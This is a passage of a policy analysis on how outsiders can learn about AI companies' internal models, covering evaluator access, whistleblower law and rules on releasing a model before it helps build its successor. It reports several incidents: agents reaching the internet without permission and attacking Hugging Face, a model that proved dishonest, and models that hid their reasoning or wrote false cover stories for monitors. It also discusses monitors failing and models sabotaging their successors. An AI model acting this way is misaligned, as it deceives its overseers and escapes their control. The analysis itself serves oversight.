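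The most radical proposal, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is an agreement between the United States and China to let outsiders see nearly everything that AI researchers see, apart from model weights and some other sensitive data. Cotra likes the idea because nobody would have to guess in advance which facts matter. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China, so Cotra expects a more limited system built on outside auditors.

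### Withdrawn access and too few evaluators

Evaluators are inside these companies by invitation. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising Anthropic's redactions, and it criticised them anyway, though mildly. An organisation in a less secure position might say nothing. The White House accord offers a little protection, because its signatories pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. But a company could replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one and still keep that pledge.

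A fixed publication schedule would make withdrawal more visible. If METR reported on a company every quarter and then stopped, outsiders would notice and ask why. This only works if evaluators can announce that they have lost access, so the quiet exit allowed in the Frontier Risk Report should not become a standard term. Companies may have insisted on it as a condition of joining a pilot, but it removes one of the few signals outsiders would get from a company with something to hide.

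The number of qualified people is another limit. METR's acceleration assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Repeating that work every quarter at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly twelve full-time staff. Covering GovAI's three subjects at the same depth would take about 36 staff. Employing them would cost very little compared with training a frontier model, but it would be hard to find 36 people who understand frontier AI and are willing to give up a job, and shares, at one of the companies they assess.

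More evaluators would also reduce the dependence on METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and ran the only assessment so far to cover four developers. If METR misses a kind of hazard at one company, it will probably miss it at the others too. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results.

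None of these arrangements covers a developer that refuses to take part. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. METR has tested Moonshot's public model Kimi K2 Thinking, but not what the company's staff use internally.

This also distorts comparisons between companies. A developer that lets evaluators in will have more of its failures published than one that keeps them out, even if the second has more failures. Ranking companies by the number of known incidents would reward secrecy, so scanners need to record which companies evaluators have examined, for how long and on what terms.

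## Can employees provide early warning?

Employees see internal models every day, and unlike officials and evaluators, they don't need the company's permission to look. They could also provide warning at companies that METR's pilot assessments have not included, such as xAI and all Chinese developers.

OpenAI staff knew enough in late May 2026 to give an early warning. One team noticed the agents' message board and their forbidden internet access 46 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face, but no employee is known to have told anyone outside the company.

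### Four channels

A worried employee can complain inside the company, report confidentially to a regulator, talk to a journalist, or go public by resigning or signing an open letter.

An internal complaint goes to the people who can fix the problem fastest, and the employee can show them the logs without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders learn nothing from it. A confidential report to officials lets them investigate and perhaps warn likely victims, but it doesn't inform journalists or researchers.

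A journalist can check an employee's story with other people, then publish a specific fact without naming the employee. Employees are also more likely to breach a contract by talking to a journalist than by using any other channel. Resignation statements and open letters get the most attention, but people who sign their names usually leave out confidential details, so readers learn much more about how worried the signers are than about what they saw.

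### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have offered him little help.

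That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers the employees feared came from conduct that was legal. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

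Even without such contracts, retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which the executive disputes. Other employees who cannot tell which account is true may keep quiet.

### California's protections

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places reporting duties on companies and gives new rights to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can take concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

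A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The dangerous activities don't have to be illegal, which is the main improvement over California's general whistleblower rules. But the potential harm must meet SB 53's high threshold for casualties or damage, and it must all come from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evades control.

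Other employees have protection only when they report a breach of the law. That is still useful, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to mislead people about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that staff can now report false statements in a company's safety documents. They can report them only to the authorities, but few other people could spot the falsehoods.

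It is unclear which employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading would cover anyone with some responsibility for information security. A narrow reading would cover only safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who found odd notes on a server could not know in advance which reading a court would choose.

California's law does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire contractors to test models for weaknesses. Early drafts included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors and protects people who report a significant danger even if the danger is legal and threatens only one person.

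Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous complaints. The person who complained gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the complaints every quarter. But the process only has to accept reports of catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53. An agent posting spam on a wiki is probably neither, so a company needs another way for employees to report warning signs like that, such as the process OpenAI announced in September.

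If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, too little to worry one with over $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous complaint, and that the law does not forbid them to try.

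SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state that one of its models poses a specific danger only if there has been an incident or the danger appears in a risk assessment. Otherwise, individual employees have to decide whether to report it. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that this gives employees a moral responsibility far greater than their employers' legal responsibility.

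### The European reporting tool

The EU's AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can send reports and documents anonymously. They can then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which helps because a first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use the channel.

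Reports must concern a violation of the AI Act, so a danger that involves no violation does not qualify. Many dangers would still qualify, because the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It is unsettled whether the Act covers models that a company never releases.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation only since 2 August 2026, after the tool launched, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged that anyone who used the tool before then risked retaliation. An OpenAI employee who reported the agents in May would have had no protection under the directive for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

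The directive, which dates from 2019, goes further than California's law by protecting some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or when the public is in imminent danger. But it works through the employment laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip and probably couldn't rely on European law if the company then fired them.

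### The American bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or their own managers. No contract could waive these rights, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's in 2024. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back and double their lost pay.

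The bill has no casualty threshold. It covers security lapses that could let someone steal leading AI technology, as well as a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. A company could argue that its response was appropriate because it was still dealing with the problem when the employee reported it, but the employee would only need a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

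Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it, when it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. The wider politics became less promising in September, when bipartisan talks on AI safety stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

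| | California (SB 53) | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Tool open since November 2025; protection since August 2026 | Bill in committee; similar text offered as a defence-bill amendment |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for serious-incident risk; other employees for breaches of law | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Employees and contractors, current or former |
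| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses; breaches of federal law; poor responses to serious dangers |
| Does a legal danger qualify? | Yes, if catastrophic and reported by a covered employee | Not on its own | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
| Who can receive the report | Attorney General, federal authorities, people inside the company | AI Office, other authorities, people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside the company |
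| Does it protect disclosure to the press? | Not explicitly | In limited circumstances | No |

If a member of the OpenAI team that noticed the internet access in May had wanted to tell the authorities, California law would have protected them only if they held a job it covers and had reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe. Some stray internet traffic would hardly have been enough. Grassley's bill would have made protection easier to claim, because the employee could have argued that OpenAI was failing to fix a serious danger. The bill's requirement that the danger be "specific" could still have been a problem, because nobody yet knew what the agents would attack.

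### What staff warnings revealed in 2026

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. So many people signed that companies could hardly punish them all, and outsiders learned that the concern was widespread. But the signatories were requesting a policy and did not point scanners to any particular hazard. The public did not hear about the German wiki for another 38 days.

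Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over concerns about irresponsible development, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resignation went viral. Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. By the end of the month, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax", had signed the White House accord with company leaders.

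Coxon's warning may have contributed to this, but companies were also disclosing new break-ins by their agents that month. In Congress, however, Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and wrote about it after Coxon's resignation. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warned, as Coxon had, that companies were taking unprecedented risks with society. As evidence, Benton cited two incidents that were already public, the Hugging Face attack and an episode in which Anthropic's models had manipulated people online. Benton added the judgement that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. An insider's opinion on that deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

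*More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Josh Engels was leaving Google. He and Joe Benton, who had quit Anthropic's safety team, were both moving to independent safety work, Benton at METR. Moves like these may help scanners more than the statements that accompany them. Someone who has worked on a developer's safety team has a better idea of what METR should put in its questionnaires, even if a contract prevents them from explaining why. *Joe Benton Quits Anthropic Safety Team* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Benton also called for incident reporting, minimum safety standards and independent evaluations. Incident reporting would reduce the need for staff to take risks to warn outsiders.

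The most serious allegations came on 24 November, when Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

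This comes closer to identifying a specific hazard than anything in the letter or the resignations. An evaluator with inside access could compare a model's written reasoning with what it did, and a member of Congress could ask whether staff had seen false reasoning and when. But the article does not name the models or tests, or date the failures, so outsiders could not tell whether one model had failed one difficult test or several had failed repeatedly during ordinary work.

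The number of sources is only somewhat reassuring, because some of them worked outside the two companies, and colleagues who discuss the same rumour are not independent witnesses. Neither company denied the allegations in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when this was costly.

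Insiders gave more precise information when reporters already had a lead. For example, they told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks. But that disclosure came more than three months after the agents' first posts.

None of the prominent staff warnings of 2026 alerted the public to a specific hazard before it caused harm. Other warnings may have succeeded without outsiders hearing about them, because an internal complaint that led to a quick fix would leave no public trace, and California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about those reports each year, which may at least show whether employees are making any.

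### Evidence from corporate fraud

Economists have measured how often employees in other industries expose wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, while the media and industry regulators exposed 13% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, exposed 7%.

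Those figures include only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same economists, estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light. If the same was true of the earlier sample, employees exposed roughly 6% of all frauds.

Financial rewards made a large difference. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Speaking up also often harmed their careers. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

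These results carry over to AI only roughly. Fraud is illegal and leaves financial records that investigators know how to read, while an AI hazard may be legal and ambiguous. Exposing fraud is still worthwhile after years of losses, but a warning about AI is much less useful once the damage has happened. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill pays a reward, so the 14% may be a better guide than the 41%. But AI researchers are in demand and can usually find another job, and some joined these companies specifically to make AI safer. More than a thousand of them signed a letter, which is rare in a company committing fraud.

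Financial law may become more useful as AI companies go public, which Anthropic has already done. An employee who believes a listed company misled investors about its models can report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The employee would have to show that the company deceived investors about something important to them, so a danger it had openly described would not count.

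### Fewer people who know

A secret known to hundreds of people is hard to keep, while a small team may keep one for years. If each of n witnesses has the same independent chance p of telling an outsider, then:

chance that an outsider hears = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each witness independently has a 1% chance of talking (an invented figure), the chance that at least one talks is 95% with 300 witnesses, 18% with 20, and 5% with five. But people on the same team face the same pressures, so the real chance for large groups is lower than these figures.

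Only a few employees can see some of the most important projects. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the companies restricted access to their findings on cryptography. Stix and colleagues recommend giving staff access to advanced internal systems only as they need it, possibly with security clearances. That would make theft and insider misuse harder, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice that something was wrong. A company could partly offset this loss by letting a few safety staff see all its projects and giving them a protected right to report what they find.

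As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will witness it, even if companies don't try to keep it secret. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. If a project that once needed 300 engineers needs only 20 people to supervise agents, outsiders lose most of their potential sources. Those 20 also see less of the work, because they read summaries and alerts instead of doing each step themselves.

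Employees may also see a problem without recognising it. No whistleblower law would have helped when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, because nobody there thought there was anything to report.

### Money, disagreement and weak regulators

Employees who warn the public could lose their jobs and lower the value of their shares, which are often worth more than several years' salary. Their friends could face the same losses, and so could a spouse, who in San Francisco may well work at a rival company. The EU directive protects relatives, but SB 53 does not. Former employees may be freer to talk, but what they know soon goes out of date. If a company's best model changes every few months, someone who left in June cannot say much about the one its staff are using in December.

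Staff also disagree about how serious the problems are. Some of Mills's sources thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. An outsider cannot settle this by counting how many staff are worried, particularly since worried staff are more likely to call a journalist. Disagreement matters less when staff report events, because two researchers who put very different odds on a catastrophe may still agree that an agent switched off a monitor on a particular day.

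A regulator who receives such a report may lack the authority or expertise to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. It recommends that the state bring in specialists to evaluate employees' reports. Until the state does so, employees could risk their careers to send reports that nobody in the office understands.

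The AI Office is in a better position because of its legal powers, and it could use one accurate tip to decide which documents to demand. If an employee had told the office in June that OpenAI's agents were posting on outside websites, officials could have requested the logs by name, though OpenAI might have disputed their authority over an internal model. A tip like that can be useful without proof if it includes a date, a description of what happened and some indication of where the records are.

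### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to stop staff from talking freely, because leaks, like detailed public reports, can help rivals and attackers. California's legislators accepted part of this argument when they kept employees' reports out of public records. They found that such reports could contain information that might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

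Leaks can also damage safety work inside a company. Researchers need to write down half-formed worries without fearing that they will be published, and managers who fear leaks will tell fewer people about a problem, including some who could have helped to solve it. An anonymous source also chooses which facts to pass on, and colleagues who think the story is misleading can't correct it without breaking their own confidentiality agreements.

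These arguments are much weaker when an employee talks to a regulator or reveals only that an incident happened. A company could write its confidentiality agreements to let employees disclose the date of an incident, the kind of behaviour involved and whether it has stopped. In late May, an OpenAI employee could have given warning in one sentence, by saying that research agents had used a software server to get onto the internet without permission.

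## Should models be released before they help build successors?

Most outsiders cannot use companies' internal models and learn about them only second-hand, from reports, evaluators and employees. Another proposal would bar a company from using a new model to build the next one until it had released the new model to the public. Outsiders would then regain the user reports, independent scores and misuse cases that a release creates.

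### Amodei's waiting period

The idea builds on a plan to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme, companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a future model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow.

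In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei proposes a waiting period to stop companies from reaching that extreme. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

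Anthropic is trying a shorter delay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Staff could still use the model for other work during that time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

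Häggström calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, waiting 14 days each time would delay that loss by at most 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allow for this and use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's own modelling to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

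A waiting period alone would give outsiders no new signals, because the company could keep the model secret throughout.

### The release rules

Patel supports the waiting period but would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days of that time. The rule would apply to the whole industry. Before release, companies could take time to make a model honest and build filters against misuse. They could also make the public version refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to build their own successors while American companies were still waiting. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also available to the public, so a version with safeguards would count as a release.

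Brinton proposed a simpler rule eight days earlier, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development, with no further wait after release. Brinton concedes that this would not slow development enough on its own, but considers it clear, affordable for the companies and compatible with an American lead over China.

The table applies each rule to Mythos, treating 24 February, when an early version became available inside Anthropic, as the end of training.

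| Rule | When a model may help build its successor | Must the public have it first? | Earliest date for Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days after training | No | 10 March |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days after training | No | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton's rule | On public release | Yes | 9 June |
| Patel's rule | 90 days after public release | Yes | 7 September |

The last two dates assume that Anthropic would still have released Fable 5 on 9 June, though it would have had a strong reason to release the model sooner. A real rule would also have to specify whether an interruption, like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June, stops the clock.

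Suppose a model causes harm 20 days after it starts helping to build its successor. Outsiders would have had 20 days to examine it beforehand under Brinton's rule and 110 days under Patel's, but under Amodei's they might not have known it existed.

### From public safety to internal use

Brinton's title, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, summarises the main argument for both release rules. Patel's version of it has three steps:

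1. If a company considers a model too dangerous to release, it doubts that the model will refuse harmful requests or that its monitors will catch the model when it does something dangerous.
2. Building a successor is riskier than serving the public, because a misaligned model could pass its faults on to a more capable one.
3. A company that cannot trust a model with the public therefore cannot trust it to build its successor.

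The case for releasing models first is weaker if a company worries more about misuse by the public than about misbehaviour by the model. A model might have no harmful goals but still explain how to make a weapon to anyone who found the right wording. Suppose one harmful request in 100,000 gets past the safeguards. A million such requests from the public would then produce ten successes on average, compared with 0.001 for 100 requests from employees. The model could therefore be unfit for release but tolerable inside the company, with vetted staff and close monitoring.

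Patel answers that weak monitoring undermines both uses. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, Patel sees no reason to trust them to catch rogue agents poisoning future models' training data or leaving back doors in test environments.

This argument is only partly convincing. A filter for biological weapons looks for recognisable subject matter, while a monitor for sabotage looks for things like unexplained changes to code, so a company could be good at one and bad at the other. But both kinds of monitoring can rely on reading a model's reasoning, and both could fail if the model hid that reasoning, as insiders told Axios some of the most advanced models had done.

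The case for an exception also assumes that companies closely control the models they use internally. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that two AI policy researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said in October that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". GPT-5.6 Sol was running with reduced safeguards when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A company that wants an exception should therefore have to demonstrate its controls to someone outside the company.

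How well Patel's argument applies depends on why a company holds a model back, as two recent decisions show. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest, which would be at least as worrying in a model doing AI research, so the argument fits that case well. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up. Amodei's stated reason is that the filters against misuse need to improve, which does not by itself imply that the models would sabotage research. But Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times, so it is not treating internal use as safe by default.

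It is also debatable whether release is the smaller risk. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, says the risk of catastrophic misuse is quite low for models like Mythos but predicts real trade-offs with stronger ones. It acknowledges that holding back the first model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce misuse in the short term. Biological weapons are the hardest case because they are harder to defend against than cyberattacks.

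The post still favours releasing a model before using it for AI research, at least once models can nearly automate that research. A model capable of taking over would get its goals from whichever model built it, so checks made when it is released could come too late. Companies can learn about a model's alignment by using it internally, but the post suggests they start with work less sensitive than AI research.

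### What 90 days of public use would show

Once a model is released, the public tries far more things with it than a company's testers can. If the model misbehaves once in a million tasks, testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers run 100 million tasks in 90 days, it should happen about 100 times. Release would also give outsiders independent test scores and evidence of misuse.

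Outsiders would still have to recognise the problem in time. If a 90-day period had started with the agents' first post on the German wiki, it would have ended 13 days before the Reuters story. Paying customers might report problems sooner, but 90 days without a reported problem would not prove that a model was safe.

Some behaviour would not appear in public use. Few customers would run about 1,200 agents together on hacking problems, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. Customers also cannot give a model access to the developer's training code or let it change the monitoring system, so a model that planned to sabotage its successor would have no opportunity to do so in public use. A capable model might recognise this and behave well until it had the opportunity. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds Patel's essay largely persuasive but doubts that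 a trouble-free public period is strong evidence that a model can safely build successors.

Patel concedes that the public version may refuse to do frontier AI research, which makes this problem worse because outsiders then couldn't watch it do the work the rule is about. Independent evaluators would need a version without that restriction, preferably with tools and computing power similar to those of the company's researchers. They could then look for sabotage while the public looked for other problems.

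Much internal activity would also fall outside the rules. They would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack or the wiki takeover, because neither group of agents was building a successor. Public experience with similar models might still have made people quicker to suspect AI agents.

### Which models and which work to cover

A rule needs a threshold, or every small update would start a new wait. But if the rule compared each model only with the previous one, a company could avoid the wait by improving in small steps. Suppose the wait applies to a gain of three points on a capability index, and a company produces a new model every month that is two points better than the last. No single step reaches the threshold, but after a year the company has gained 24 points.

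annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids this by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait. In the example, the second monthly model would be four points ahead of that one and would have to wait. A minimum level of capability would exempt harmless models.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as building a successor. If the rule covered only research, a company could have its new model write training data for the next one and describe this as product work. A broad definition might cover ordinary programming that speeds up research only slightly. annawang's alternative is to bar all internal use except safety testing during the wait. This is easier to check, but it would also stop staff from using the model for unrelated office work, so companies would resist it more.

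To allow checking, annawang proposes that developers file a hash of each model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a model's exact weights, and changing even one weight changes it. The auditor can then confirm that a particular model existed by a certain date without receiving a copy that could be stolen. The wait would start at about ten days and might rise to 90. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty, and the auditor could approve early use of a specific model in an emergency.

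A hash cannot show what staff did with the model, so an auditor would also need usage logs and access to the people who keep them. Patel's rule is also harder to apply if a company trains the public version to refuse certain requests, because its weights, and therefore its hash, then differ from those of the internal version. Someone would have to judge whether the two are similar enough for experience with one to count as experience with the other.

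The company could also release the model in name only, for example by charging a prohibitive price or limiting it to a handful of users. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that release to a few chosen partners loses most of the benefits. A release would give scanners useful evidence only if independent researchers could buy enough access to test the model and were allowed to publish their findings.

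### Developers abroad

An American rule would not bind a Chinese developer's internal research. Rivals could also use the newly released American models for their own research or train their models on the outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of releasing models but says the benefits outweigh it. Filters that block requests for help with frontier research could reduce the problem, though they would do less to stop rivals from training on ordinary answers.

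According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That may justify a wait of a few months. Lifland doubts that the lead is enough, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the lead would last, and so thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Inspectors would then have to check foreign companies' internal models as well, which is much harder than checking whether a product is on sale.

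The same problem arises between American companies. Amodei writes that they are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company could lose most of its lead if it were the only one to wait 90 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should accept that loss. If it doesn't, a law that covered every American developer would at least remove the disadvantage of being the first to wait.

### Pressure to release too early

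At present, a company that delays a release to improve its filters loses sales but can keep using the model for research. Under either release rule, each extra week of safety work would also delay that research by a week. This would give companies a new reason to cut short testing that protects the public. For a company that expects to profit mainly from its next model, the research delay could matter more than the lost sales.

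Research already seems to be a major use of Anthropic's computing power. AdamYedidia quotes Patel's summary of a leaked letter in which the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, and that the company uses more than 70% of its computing power for training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

A release rule would therefore need a separate safety standard that a company had to meet before the rule's time period began. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk. If, to protect the public, officials blocked only a model's release, Patel's rule would also stop the company from using the model to build its successor. Officials might then hesitate to block a dangerous release, or might block a release to hold back a company they disliked.

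An exception could ease that pressure when misuse is the only reason to withhold a model. The company could use the model for research after a fixed wait if independent evaluators had tested it with internal tools and confirmed that the monitoring worked. The company would also have to announce that the model existed and describe its abilities in general terms. Scanners would learn less than from a release, but the company would no longer have to choose between stopping its research and releasing a model it could not yet protect from misuse.
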